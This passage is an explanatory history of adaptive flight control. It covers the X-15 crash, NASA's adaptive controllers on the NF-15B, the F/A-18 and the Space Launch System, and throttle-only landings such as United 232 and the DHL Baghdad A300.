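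The display made things worse. At 1:27, Adams had switched his main attitude indicator to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. According to *The Crash of the X-15A-3*, by the aviation history site Check-Six, the same needle could show either roll or yaw, and Adams responded to a roll reading by turning the nose left or right. Barshi and colleagues also think he responded as if the indicator were in its normal mode. Turning the nose could not centre a needle that was showing roll. The automatic rockets would have resisted the turn if they had been on. The aircraft was flying sideways by the time it had fallen to about 240,000 feet, and it entered a spin.

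Ground control could not see this happening, because radar showed the aircraft's path but no instrument in the control room showed its heading. Above the atmosphere, an aircraft follows almost the same arc whichever way it points, so the reassurances were roughly right about the path even as the nose turned away from it.

About ten seconds into the spin, a safety circuit cut off the yaw damper. The circuit's designers had meant it to detect a broken gyroscope, and they assumed that any yaw rate reading above 20 degrees per second came from one. But the gyroscope was working, and the aircraft really was turning that fast. Again, nothing in the cockpit indicated that the damper was off.

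The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, through some combination of Adams's control inputs and its own stability. During the spin, his large commands and the fast rotation had hidden the oscillation that the gain changer relied on, and every gain had risen to its maximum. As the aircraft dived into thicker air, the gains needed to fall, but they stayed high because the signals were still saturated. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum speed, about once every one and a half seconds, leaving Adams with no effective control in pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the loads exceeded what the structure could bear.

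### What caused the crash

The board that investigated the accident in 1967 and 1968 attributed it mainly to the pilot. According to Check-Six, the board concluded that the electrical disturbance had distracted Adams, that he had misread the display and that he might have had vertigo. Cockpit film showed the instruments working correctly while he seemed unaware of his heading. However, in a history published by NASA (2015), a member of the X-15 team recalls that the electrical trouble made the inertial instruments unreliable. The two accounts may concern different readings, since the heading could have been right while the height and speed, which disagreed with radar, were wrong.

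Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They blame the untested probe, the lack of a reliable backup for the inertial data at high altitude, and the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to alert him. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) similarly argue that failures in the electrical system, controls and instruments shaped Adams's decisions. These papers share their authors with NASA's 2014 reanalysis, so they do not independently confirm it.

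Thompson and Welsh blamed the controller more. They accepted that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation, but wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved" because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. Barshi and colleagues agree that the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but the two accounts differ on how much the MH-96 contributed to the spin. Its automatic rocket switching supports Thompson and Welsh, since noise could not have switched off the rockets in this way on an X-15 with fixed gains. The display and the silence from the ground support the NASA reanalysis, since Adams could have stopped the turn by hand if he had recognised it.

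Dydek and colleagues approached the accident as a control problem and asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have survived it. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. Their model of the aircraft near each planned flight condition has the form

ẋ = A·x + B·Λ·u + d

where x contains the angles and rates of rotation, along with some accumulated errors, u contains the movements of the control surfaces, and d is a constant disturbance. Λ is a diagonal matrix like the one in Jiang's account of passive design, with an entry of 0.2 for the damaged surface.

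With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun into a dive, and the controller went into a limit cycle. Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a two-part design. The first part is a set of fixed gains calculated for ten points along the planned flight, and it includes terms that build up over time to counter a steady drift. The second part adds corrections whose size depends on the difference between the aircraft's motion and that of a healthy reference model. Before adapting, it subtracts the part of the error caused by surfaces that have reached their limits, because changing the gains cannot make those surfaces move further. In the same simulated failure, this controller completed the flight about as well as it did with a healthy aircraft.

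That result is good evidence that the design tolerates a large, lasting loss of one surface, but weaker evidence about the 1967 flight. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking during the planned maneuver. It also did not reproduce the recovery from the spin, probably because Adams used recovery techniques that the simulated controller lacked. The order of events on the real flight also fits a lasting surface failure poorly, because the arcing stopped at 3:46, eight seconds before Adams reported the spin, and his aircraft later recovered. The model also omits the reaction rockets, which were the controls that the noise had disabled, and it replaces the pilot with an automatic loop, so it cannot reproduce a pilot misreading a display.

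In 1970, Thompson and Welsh published traces of the crash flight's altitude, attitude, pitch gain and right tail actuator. The traces show the gain repeatedly falling and recovering, which points to an intermittent fault in the adaptation. But Dydek and colleagues later wrote that recorded data from the flight were unavailable, and they reconstructed the events from the radio transcript.

The simulation also does not show how much of the improvement came from adaptation. The new controller measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did and started from better fixed gains, but the paper does not test those gains alone. The stability proof applies near the planned trajectory, and a spinning aircraft is no longer near it. The paper's claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller therefore goes well beyond the evidence. A later version,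 *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), more cautiously examines how the controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

### Aborting the mission or disengaging the controller

Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. The aircraft would still have had to coast over the top of its arc and re-enter, but Adams could have dropped the experiments and concentrated on pointing the nose in the right direction. Switching off the probe should also have stopped the arcing, though nobody in the control room knew the probe was the source.

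The decision rule from the previous section favours an abort even on weak evidence. If losing the pilot and aircraft is a thousand times as bad as losing one flight's data, an abort is worthwhile when it has more than about a 0.1 percent chance of preventing the loss. However, malfunctions were routine. In March 1967, Adams's inertial computer failed near the top of a climb and he landed safely, and the MH-96 recovered from several momentary failures on other flights. A rule that ended the experiments at every warning light would have lost the programme a lot of data.

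However, the combination of warnings on flight 3-65 was unusual. A faulty instrument can explain a warning light, but not noise on every telemetry channel, large control movements and disengaged dampers as well. One arcing motor caused them all, so they were not independent faults, but together they showed that the trouble had reached systems that should have been isolated from it. Ground control had all of this evidence by 2:19, 95 seconds before Adams reported the spin.

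Adams escalated by reporting the lights, the dampers and finally the strange handling, but the replies left him with the same tasks and plan. Each side also had information the other needed. Ground control had the radar and telemetry, while Adams had the only heading display. Asking him to read out his heading might have revealed the drift. The board later recommended a heading indicator in the control room, and NASA also installed an attitude display there, as Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* describes.

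Pilots were supposed to disengage the MH-96 when they switched to the separate rocket stick, but Barshi and colleagues think Adams forgot. They judge that disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle later in the flight. Adams might still have entered the spin, because disengaging it would not have corrected his reading of the display. It was also risky, since a pilot was unlikely to survive re-entry from high altitude without any automatic damping, according to NASA's 1971 report.

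The MH-96 controller already had a less drastic fallback in its fixed-gain channels, which ran alongside the adaptive ones. NASA considered their gains high enough for satisfactory emergency flying throughout the X-15's range. Adams could also have lowered the gain by hand. After the spin, however, he would have had to diagnose the oscillation within 24 seconds, while in an inverted dive and with no light indicating that the controller was at fault.

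## NASA's adaptive controllers with limited authority

Nothing in the X-15's MH-96 controller stopped its gains from rising past the point of instability. When NASA engineers flew adaptive controllers on piloted jets in the 2000s, they kept a fixed controller as the main one and let an adaptive part add a bounded correction to its commands. Engineers call such a bound *limited authority*. It limits both the harm a badly learned correction can do and the help a good one can give. NASA tested this approach on a modified F-15 in 2006, on a modified F/A-18 in 2011, and then on the Space Launch System, the rocket that launches its Artemis missions to the Moon.

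### A neural network on a modified F-15

The NF-15B was an F-15 fighter with canards, a pair of small wings ahead of the main ones. Its fixed controller used *dynamic inversion*. A model of an aircraft normally predicts the pitch or roll acceleration that a movement of the control surfaces will produce. An inversion controller uses the model in reverse to calculate the surface positions that should produce the acceleration the pilot commands with the stick. A separate reference model described how an easy-to-fly aircraft would respond to the stick, and feedback corrected the differences between that response and the aircraft's actual motion.

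This kind of controller depends on its model of the aircraft. An F-15's horizontal tail surfaces, called *stabilators*, move together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to roll it. If the left one freezes, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching force and also rolls the aircraft, but the onboard model still describes two working stabilators. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the fixed controller therefore added to the unwanted motion after such a failure. The team had to replace the fixed controller's yaw channel with a simpler conventional design before the adaptive part could compensate for the failure.

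The adaptive part consisted of three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw. Each one multiplied a handful of signals by adjustable weights, summed the results and added the total to the fixed controller's command. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the rule that changed the weights 80 times a second. With the absolute value of the error in the damping term, as is usual for this method, it is

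ΔW = −G · (U·B + L·|U|·W) · Δt

Here W is a weight, B is the signal it multiplies, U is the feedback's correction for the current error, G is the learning rate and Δt is 0.0125 seconds. The first term moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and moves it further when its signal is larger. The second term, scaled by L, pulls the weight back towards zero so that it does not grow without limit. The networks received no information about which surface had failed or where the surfaces were.

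The team restricted this learning with a dead zone, which kept the networks from adapting to small errors. To set its width, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, recorded the errors and added 20 percent. They also capped the size of each weight.

A further safeguard, the *floating limiter*, monitored the networks' output. The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, while the main flight controls ran on four redundant channels, so the limiter had to catch computer failures as well as bad learning. It kept a window around the current command, within which the command could change at any speed. The window drifted slowly to centre on the command, which allowed the large, steady correction that a lopsided aircraft needs. If the command moved too fast, it reached the edge of the window and the limiter slowed it down. If it stayed at the edge too long, or crossed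 a fixed outer boundary, the limiter disengaged the whole research system and returned the aircraft to its ordinary controls. The limiter caused no false disengagements in normal flying, though it triggered a few times during aggressive manoeuvres.

Unlike a Simplex decision module, the floating limiter checked only the networks' commands, not the aircraft's state, so it could stop a sudden bad command but not a small or gradual one. The team also had no onboard check on structural loads, because the model that predicted them was too big for the flight computer. Instead, they chose manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70 percent of the design limit and monitored the aircraft from the ground. Aileron loads still reached 84 percent of the limit a few times.

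The fallback also limited the experiment. The engineers could have frozen the stabilator at any angle, but they kept it within 4 degrees of its normal position because, at larger angles, an unexpected return to the ordinary controls would have jolted the aircraft too violently.

### Two pilots and a frozen stabilator

Two NASA test pilots flew in formation with an F-18 while the computer held the left stabilator still. They scored the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. Scores of 1 to 3 mean that it is satisfactory as it is, 4 to 6 that its deficiencies call for improvement, and 7 to 9 that they are major. The project's target was to move the damaged aircraft up by one of these bands. With no failure, both pilots gave a 2 for holding a precise position. With the failure, they gave these scores for the same task:

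| Frozen position of the stabilator | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, with adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch. Pilot A's best case was with the stabilator frozen 2 degrees away. He said the aircraft felt less sluggish and that he no longer noticed the coupling between pitch and roll. Measurements support him, showing that the roll caused by a pitch command fell by about 30 percent near the aircraft's natural pitching frequency.

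Pilot B, however, experienced a *pilot-induced oscillation* in roll, in which a pilot's corrections come late enough to reinforce the motion they are meant to stop. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced it by putting the weights recorded in flight into a model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. The main cause was a weight in the pitch network that fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch command. This weight reduced the pitching that a roll command caused, but it also distorted the response in roll. In the model, changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50 cancelled the distortion and restored a normal roll response.

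The roll network never made this change in flight because the errors that should have driven it were inside the dead zone. Formation flying consists mostly of small pitch corrections, and even during the oscillation the roll errors stayed below the threshold. The engineers had set that threshold using rougher manoeuvres, so errors below it were still large enough for a pilot holding a precise position to rate the aircraft 7. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend a smaller dead zone, but that would also make the networks more sensitive to errors that need no correction.

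The other reason for the mixed results was that the pilots learned too. Pilot A's first flight with the failure and no adaptation went badly, and he gave a 5 for precise flying and a 6 for moving into position. An unrelated fault ended the flight before he could try the networks. When he flew the same failure again without adaptation, he gave a 3 for both. His later flight with the networks was a full band better than his first attempt, but his second flight without them shows that practice could account for all of the improvement.

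The stick recordings show that he and his colleague had learned, without being aware of it, to move the stick diagonally, adding enough roll to each pitch command to offset the frozen surface. This left the networks less to correct, but it may also have interfered with their learning. If pitch and roll always rise and fall together, many different combinations of weights cancel the same error, and the learning rule cannot identify the one that will work when the pilot flies differently.

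Bomben and colleagues tried giving the networks better data by having the pilot pitch the nose up and down before starting the task. In a harder test, tracking a target through a 3g turn, this improved pilot A's scores from 4 and 5 to 3 and 3 with the stabilator 4 degrees away. But at 2 degrees, his score for acquiring the target worsened from 3 to 5. They also recommended using guest pilots, who would meet the severe failures without having practised on mild ones.

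The tests had two pilots and mostly one score per condition, so one-point differences mean little. The roll oscillation is firmer evidence, because the recorded weights account for it. The tests also provide little evidence of how the networks would handle an unplanned failure, because the designers had tuned the system extensively in a piloted simulator. Bomben and colleagues say this tuning "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

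### Three simpler controllers on an F/A-18

In its next project, NASA studied how simple an adaptive controller could be and still help, partly with certification in mind. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues note in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft, and that each adaptive term adds to the testing needed. In 2011 the team flew three designs on a modified F/A-18, each added to a fixed inversion controller like the one on the NF-15B.

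The simplest had in effect one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll. In roll, it added θ·p to the command, where p is the roll rate, and changed θ according to

dθ/dt = Γ · k · e · p

Here e is the roll rate of the reference model minus the measured roll rate, Γ is the learning rate and k is a positive constant. If the aircraft is rolling in the right direction but too slowly, e and p have the same sign, θ rises and the controller adds a push in that direction. If the aircraft is rolling too fast, θ falls and the controller resists.

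In a simulator, this rule learned too much during rapid manoeuvres, until the control surfaces could not move fast enough and the aircraft became unstable. The damped design therefore divided the learning rate by 1 + N·p², which slowed learning when the aircraft was rotating fast, and included a term that restrained θ. The most complex design added another adjustable number for each axis, σ, which entered the command directly instead of multiplying the rotation rate, so it could counter disturbances unrelated to damping, such as pitching caused by a roll command.

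To test the designs, the engineers made roll commands also affect pitch. Miller's *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (2014) lists the scores three pilots gave for precise tracking. The table shows them beside one pilot's scores for a healthy aircraft, taken from Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues' *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*.

| Controller | Three pilots' scores with the coupling failure | One pilot's assessment of a healthy aircraft |
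|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller only | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |
| Simplest adaptive design | 4, 3, 2 | Satisfactory |
| Damped design | 4, 3, 2 | Satisfactory |
| Damped design with σ | 3, 2, 2 | As bad as 5 when acquiring a target |

With the coupling failure, the most complex design scored 3, 2 and 2, the same as a healthy aircraft with the fixed controller. It did equally well at precise tracking when the engineers cut the aircraft's natural resistance to rolling by 117 percent, so that the simulated air amplified each roll. But it was the only design that made a healthy aircraft noticeably worse. The pilot's abrupt commands produced brief errors, σ altered the pitch command in response, and the aircraft became less predictable. He overshot the target, corrected harder and produced more errors. The oscillation stopped when he made gentler movements, which he described as having "had to back out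 of the loop a little bit".

The damped design failed more dangerously. During one formation test with reduced roll damping, the controller had already learned the correct value of θ when the test aircraft strayed into air swirling off the other aircraft's wingtip. The swirl pushed steadily on one wing, producing a steady roll error, but the controller could respond only by changing its estimate of the damping. Over about two seconds, θ went from the correct value through zero to an equal value with the opposite sign. This first removed the controller's correction and then doubled the effect of the original failure, and the pilot experienced a severe roll oscillation. A milder version occurred when the same pilot held opposite roll and rudder in a turn.

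The warehouse cart makes the same mistake when it attributes a speed sensor fault to drag. Hanson and colleagues proposed filtering out steady errors before they reach the roll controller, as they had already done in pitch. The simplest design, which had looked the most dangerous in simulation, showed no significant side effects in flight, though it also did the least to reduce coupling.

None of the designs reliably helped with a frozen stabilator. Pilot D gave all four configurations the same score for precise tracking. Pilot C saw a slight improvement with the simplest design but not with the damped one, because θ kept swinging. The most complex design greatly reduced the measured errors in pitch and roll, yet Schaefer and colleagues found that its scores were no better than the damped design's. An error measure shows how closely the aircraft followed the reference model, but not how hard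 the pilot worked or whether he could predict what the aircraft would do next. Partly for this reason, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity and Pilot Workload Metrics for the Evaluation of Adaptive Flight Controls*, proposed separate measures of pilot workload and a scale for the annoying side effects of adaptation.

### A rocket controller that returns to its baseline

The Space Launch System steers by swivelling its engines. The rocket can tip over in the wind if its controller responds too weakly, but too strong a response can shake its flexible body or set the propellant sloshing. Engineers prepare a table of gains, which set how strongly the controller responds, to balance these dangers through the ascent. The table works as long as their model of the rocket is about right. In 1995 a Conestoga rocket flew with a controller designed around the wrong frequency for one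 of the rocket's bending vibrations. The controller kept swinging the nozzles in response to the vibration until the hydraulic fluid ran out and the rocket went out of control.

*Adaptive augmenting control* is NASA's protection against errors of this kind. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, give its guiding principle as "do no harm": it should improve a badly behaved rocket, leave a well-behaved one almost alone, and return to the standard design when the trouble is over. It multiplies the standard command by a single gain k for each axis. Leaving out the limits and simplifying one filter, k follows

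(1/c) · dk/dt = Kₑ·yₑ − Kₛ·yₛ − (k − 1)

The signal yₑ measures how far the rocket's motion differs from that of a reference model, and it raises the gain k. The signal yₛ measures rapid oscillation in the engine commands, a sign of bending or sloshing, and it lowers k. The constants Kₑ and Kₛ set how strongly each signal affects k, and c sets the speed of the response. The last term, called *leakage*, always pulls k back towards 1. If the error term holds steady at 0.4 and the oscillation term at 0.1, k settles at 1.3. When both terms fall to zero, k gradually returns to 1, leaving the standard controller unmodified.

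Like the MH-96, this controller uses oscillation as a signal for adjusting its gain, but it returns the gain toward 1 instead of keeping it near the edge of instability. Leakage also serves the same purpose as the NF-15B's dead zone, although it lets even small errors change the gain slightly. Because leakage gradually erases past adaptation, the gain stays above 1 only while some error persists.

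The gain always stays between 0.5 and 2. Rocket engineers normally require the standard design to stay stable even if its gain is half or double the intended value, so the adaptive part can only move the gain within a range the design should already tolerate. If damage has reduced this margin, the limits protect the rocket less, because doubling the gain may then make it unstable. Moving between stable settings can itself cause instability, as with the two spirals earlier, so NASA also checked whether a gain that varied within the limits could destabilise the rocket.

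In *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, Orr and VanZwieten simulated an early version in ten situations without retuning it. In four, the standard controller lost the rocket and the adaptive one saved it. In one, they tripled the aerodynamic force that tips the rocket over and added a strong wind shear. The gain rose to about 1.5, which held the rocket steady. In another, they lowered the main bending frequency by 30 percent and doubled its effect on the sensor, and the gain dropped almost to its lower limit as soon as adaptation began. In the healthy case, it stayed close to 1. The designers chose the failures, but these two required opposite corrections, and the controller made both with the same parameters.

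A later two-year assessment tested the controller in a more detailed simulation, under conditions meant to break it. On average, adaptation let the rocket tolerate a further 1.8-fold error in gain. VanZwieten and colleagues describe a stability proof that covers only the error and leakage terms, in a modified version of the algorithm. Engineers knew of no way to prove stability for the oscillation term and relied on approximate methods.

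### Testing the rocket's controller on a jet

In late 2013, NASA loaded a prototype of the rocket's software into the same F/A-18. The inversion controller, which had simulated damage in 2011, now made the jet pitch like a huge, slow rocket. On each run, the aircraft climbed steeply and then lowered its nose by three-quarters of a degree per second for a little over a minute. Across 95 runs, the adaptive controller barely adapted when the simulated rocket was healthy, followed the planned path better when the rocket was sluggish, and kept the rocket's vibrations within safe bounds. The team also found several software bugs by investigating small anomalies.

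In one test, engineers deliberately made a real vibration of the jet's fuselage unstable. The controller lowered its gain and reduced the vibration, but then the gain rose again and the vibration returned. The gain kept overshooting the value needed because the filter on the oscillation signal reacted late.

NASA was also considering letting astronauts steer the rocket by hand, so two pilots tried it on 25 runs. In *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, Hanson, Miller and colleagues describe the concern that the pilot and the adaptive controller may both adjust the strength of the response at once, since each responds more strongly to a growing error. The two worked well together when the problem called for gentler control. But when the pilot needed a stronger response, Miller reports, the controller misidentified his rapid stick movements as a vibration and lowered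 the gain. The pilot then had to push harder, which made his movements look even more like a vibration.

The pilots also changed their own methods. On his first run with a healthy rocket and no adaptation, pilot A reported growing oscillations whenever he tried to correct errors tightly. By the end of the flight, he had stopped trying to correct every error and instead set a steady pitch rate, and the same configuration caused only undesirable motions. A fair comparison therefore needs back-to-back runs with and without adaptation, as on the NF-15B, and the team arranged the tests that way.

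The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission, with adaptation active until the main engines shut down. According to VanZwieten and colleagues, the gain stayed within 10 percent of 1 for nearly the whole ascent. It left that range only in yaw, between 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two solid boosters were burning out unevenly. Engineers had expected a response there, and it stayed well within the range of their simulations. The roll gain was more active than they had predicted, which they later attributed to friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel.

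That flight is good evidence for "do no harm", but it did not test whether the adaptive controller could rescue a failing rocket, because the standard controller never came close to losing the rocket. The rocket's second launch, in April 2026 (Dinner, 2026, *New videos of NASA's Artemis II launch show the absolute power*), sent four astronauts around the Moon, and they returned safely (NASA, 2026). The evidence that the adaptive part can save a rocket still comes from simulations and from a jet flown like a rocket.

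## United 232 and the Baghdad A300: flying with engine thrust alone

NASA's adaptive controllers always had some working control surfaces to command, but the crew of United Airlines Flight 232 had none. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of their DC-10 airliner broke apart at 37,000 feet, and the damage drained all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. In November 2003, a missile hit an Airbus A300 freighter over Baghdad and also knocked out all the hydraulics. The control columns no longer worked, so both crews had to give up the way of flying they had learned and steer with two engine throttles. The freighter landed without injuries. The DC-10 crashed on the runway, but most of the people aboard survived.

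### How thrust steers an aircraft

The engines under an airliner's wings sit below its centre of gravity, so extra thrust from both tips the nose up. It also adds speed, which adds lift. To turn left, the pilot gives the right engine more thrust than the left. The nose swings left, the right wing gains lift and rises, and the aircraft banks into the turn. *Manual Manipulation of Engine Throttles for Emergency Flight Control* (Burcham, Fullerton and Maine, 2004) reports that setting the two wing throttles 10 degrees apart on the MD-11, the DC-10's successor, produced a thrust difference of about 20,000 pounds, which rolled the aircraft by 1.5 degrees per second. At that rate, a 15-degree bank would take about ten seconds.

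Thrust gives very little control over speed. The position of the horizontal tail sets a *trim speed*, at which lift balances weight. If the tail is stuck, the aircraft keeps returning to that speed, so adding power mostly makes it climb.

It also overshoots. Below its trim speed the aircraft has too little lift, so it sinks and gathers speed. By the time it passes the trim speed it is descending steeply, and the extra lift then pulls it up into a climb, where it slows down again. This slow exchange of height and speed is called the *phugoid*. If drag and thrust cancel out,

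½·V² + g·h = constant

where V is speed, h is height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A standard approximation for the length of one cycle is √2·π·V/g. At 215 knots, roughly the speed at which United 232 reached the runway, that is about 50 seconds. In normal flight, small elevator movements stop the phugoid before pilots notice it.

To stop the nose from repeatedly rising and falling, a pilot using only the engines has to add power as it starts to fall and cut power as it starts to rise. This is difficult because the aircraft responds slowly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) on United 232 estimates that a manoeuvre flown with thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. Corrections in the last 20 seconds before landing therefore came too late to work fully. Small speed errors also matter. Being 5 knots away from the trim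 speed changes the rate of descent by about 500 feet per minute, according to Burcham and colleagues, and the MD-11's landing gear can take only 600 feet per minute at the aircraft's maximum landing weight.

### United 232

The engine failed at 3:16 in the afternoon. The crew heard a bang, identified the tail engine as the source and began the ordinary checklist for shutting it down. Meanwhile, the flight engineer saw that the hydraulic gauges read zero for both pressure and fluid. As the aircraft entered a descending right turn, the first officer, who was flying, said he could not control it. Captain Al Haynes took over, but the aircraft did not respond to him either. He reduced the thrust of the left engine, and the wings began to level.

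Each warning on the X-15 had several possible explanations, but on United 232 the gauges and the dead controls pointed to the same one. The crew still tried to restore the old controls by lowering a small wind-driven generator to power a backup hydraulic pump, but there was no fluid left to pump. The flight recorder shows that the control surfaces stopped moving under power about a minute after the engine failed.

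The crew also escalated the problem to United's maintenance base in San Francisco, where engineers gathered but could not suggest anything the crew did not already know. No procedure existed for a total loss of hydraulics because the manufacturer, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration had all considered it too unlikely to need one.

The crew got more useful help from Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United pilot in first class who trained and examined DC-10 crews. He offered to help through a flight attendant and reached the cockpit 13 minutes after the failure. Haynes first sent him back to look at the wings through the cabin windows. Fitch reported that the main control surfaces were not moving, and Haynes then gave him the throttles. The damaged aircraft kept pulling to the right, and Burcham and colleagues say the right engine needed about twice the thrust of the left to hold a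 heading. Fitch therefore worked the two throttles separately, one in each hand.

This freed Haynes and the first officer to talk to air traffic control, plan the landing, and keep working the control columns, which had no effect. The flight engineer dumped fuel and went to inspect the tail. With four pilots in the cockpit, the crew could keep trying the old policy while one of them used the new one.

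The crew had 44 minutes, and the NTSB found that they never achieved stable flight. Air traffic controllers at Sioux City, Iowa, had planned for them to land on a runway almost 9,000 feet long. The aircraft came out of its last turn facing a closed 6,600-foot runway, and Haynes accepted it because left turns were so difficult. Over the last 20 seconds, the DC-10 averaged 215 knots and descended at 1,620 feet per minute. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose dropped, then the right wing.

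Eighteen seconds before impact, Haynes had fallen back on the habit of a normal landing and called for Fitch to close the throttles. Fitch replied that he couldn't, "or we'll lose it". Burcham and colleagues list cutting the power near the runway as a typical mistake on a first landing with thrust alone, because it makes the aircraft sink faster and can make it roll. The right wingtip struck first, and the aircraft broke up, rolled over and burned.

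United 232 carried 296 people. The NTSB counted 111 deaths, but one more passenger died of his injuries 31 days after the crash. US regulations count an injury as fatal only if the person dies within 30 days, so the NTSB classified his as serious. Accounts that include him give a total of 112 deaths.

### Testing whether other crews could have landed it

The NTSB then had other pilots fly the same emergency in a DC-10 simulator, which investigators programmed to behave like the damaged aircraft and checked against the flight recorder. The pilots were airline captains, instructors and test pilots, all qualified on the DC-10. They could control the touchdown point, the direction or the rate of descent separately, but controlling everything at once was virtually impossible. Landing at a chosen place and speed was "a highly random event".

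The Board concluded that the damaged DC-10 could fly but that no crew could have landed it successfully on a runway. It also judged the manoeuvre "not trainable" and wrote that the crew's performance had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

The manufacturer, Douglas, nevertheless sent every DC-10 operator a letter of advice based on the simulator work. Douglas recommended short, sharp bursts of power, a long and shallow approach, and a practice approach at altitude. It also suggested pumping fuel from one wing to the other so that both engines could run at the same setting. It warned that a pilot could choose where to land or keep the descent stable, but would find it extremely difficult to do both.

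Later NASA work suggests that "not trainable" was too strong in general, though probably right for airline crews. Burcham and colleagues describe a NASA test pilot who had practised on and off for years and could still make survivable landings in a Boeing 747 simulator after at least a year without practice. Splitting the controls between two pilots also helped. In a simulator of the four-engine C-17 transport, a pilot flying alone usually missed the runway, but two pilots made three safe landings in a row when one controlled pitch with the inner engines and the other steered with the outer ones. Splitting the controls this way is harder with two engines, because each throttle affects both pitch and direction.

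### Baghdad and Japan Airlines 123

On 22 November 2003, a shoulder-launched missile hit a DHL freighter at about 8,000 feet as it climbed away from Baghdad. The left wing caught fire and all three hydraulic systems drained. Learmount's article in *Flight International* gives the fullest account of what the three crew members did. Once the flight engineer, Mario Rofail, had described the state of the hydraulics, the pilots realised that they would not get their controls back. They tested how thrust affected heading, bank, pitch and height, and eventually got the aircraft into a shallow descent, though its speed varied between 270 and 290 knots.

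The tail was stuck at a setting that suited 215 knots with the engines at climb power. Captain Eric Gennotte called for the landing gear above 5,000 feet, while flying faster than he should have been to lower it. Rofail, the flight engineer, let it fall under its own weight, and the aircraft steadied at about 215 knots. The first officer, Steeve Michielsen, then navigated to a long, straight approach. Gennotte landed in a turbulent crosswind with the nose up and a moderate rate of descent. With no steering, the A300 ran off the runway into sand.

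AIN's *DHL crew saves A300B4 after SAM hit on takeoff*, which draws on an unofficial damage report, reports 16 minutes from strike to landing, little more than a third of the time United 232 had. The accounts differ on some details, such as a low pass over the runway before the landing, which Burcham and colleagues describe but Learmount does not mention.

The Baghdad crew already knew that throttles could steer an airliner, which saved time while the wing was burning. Burcham and colleagues say that the crew had attended a safety briefing by Al Haynes, and AIN says that the captain had recently been to a seminar with him.

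The Baghdad crew were also lucky. The A300 responds to thrust unusually well, and they had daylight and clear weather, according to Aviation Today's *Safety Throttles Only Aircraft Control* (2004). They had been climbing steeply and slowly to reduce the danger from missiles, so the tail stuck at a setting for a fairly low speed. The damaged wing lost fuel as well as lift, which helped keep the aircraft balanced.

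Japan Airlines Flight 123 had more time and much worse damage. In August 1985, a bulkhead at the rear of this Boeing 747 failed at about 24,000 feet. The aircraft lost all its hydraulics and most of its tail fin, leaving the crew with the throttles and electrically driven flaps. They kept it in the air for more than 30 minutes before it hit a mountain. Of the 524 people aboard, 520 died.

The fin keeps an aircraft pointing into the airflow. Without most of it, the 747 was in a phugoid and also a persistent *Dutch roll*, in which the nose swings from side to side while the wings rock. Each cycle of the roll takes about six to eight seconds, which is close to the delay in the engines' response, so a pilot's corrections often arrive late and make the roll worse. Burcham and colleagues advise pilots to let a Dutch roll die down by itself, but an aircraft without a fin has little natural damping.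 The difference in outcome is therefore poor evidence about the skill of the three crews. The Japanese crew also had no earlier case to learn from, while Fitch had studied their accident before he boarded United 232.

### Automating the throttles

NASA began studying thrust as a backup control in 1989, after about ten accidents and incidents in 20 years that had killed some 1,200 people, according to NASA (2001). The resulting system, called *Propulsion Controlled Aircraft*, lets the pilot select a flight path and a direction while a computer works the engines. In simplified form, the rule for the thrust F of both engines together is

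F = F₀ + K₁·(γ* − γ) − K₂·q

Here γ* is the angle of climb or descent the pilot has asked for, γ is the actual angle, q is the rate at which the nose is rising, F₀ is the thrust for steady flight, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. A similar rule for direction sets the difference in thrust between the engines.

When the pilot asks for a climb, the first term raises the thrust sharply. As soon as the nose starts to move, the last term cuts the thrust, before the aircraft has reached the new path. If the nose starts to fall by itself, the same term adds power, which damps the phugoid. The thrust recorded in flight shows this pattern of a large pulse followed by a quick reduction. People flying by hand tend to make a small change and hold it until they see the nose move. Burcham and colleagues explain that by then the nose is often moving fast enough to guarantee an overshoot.

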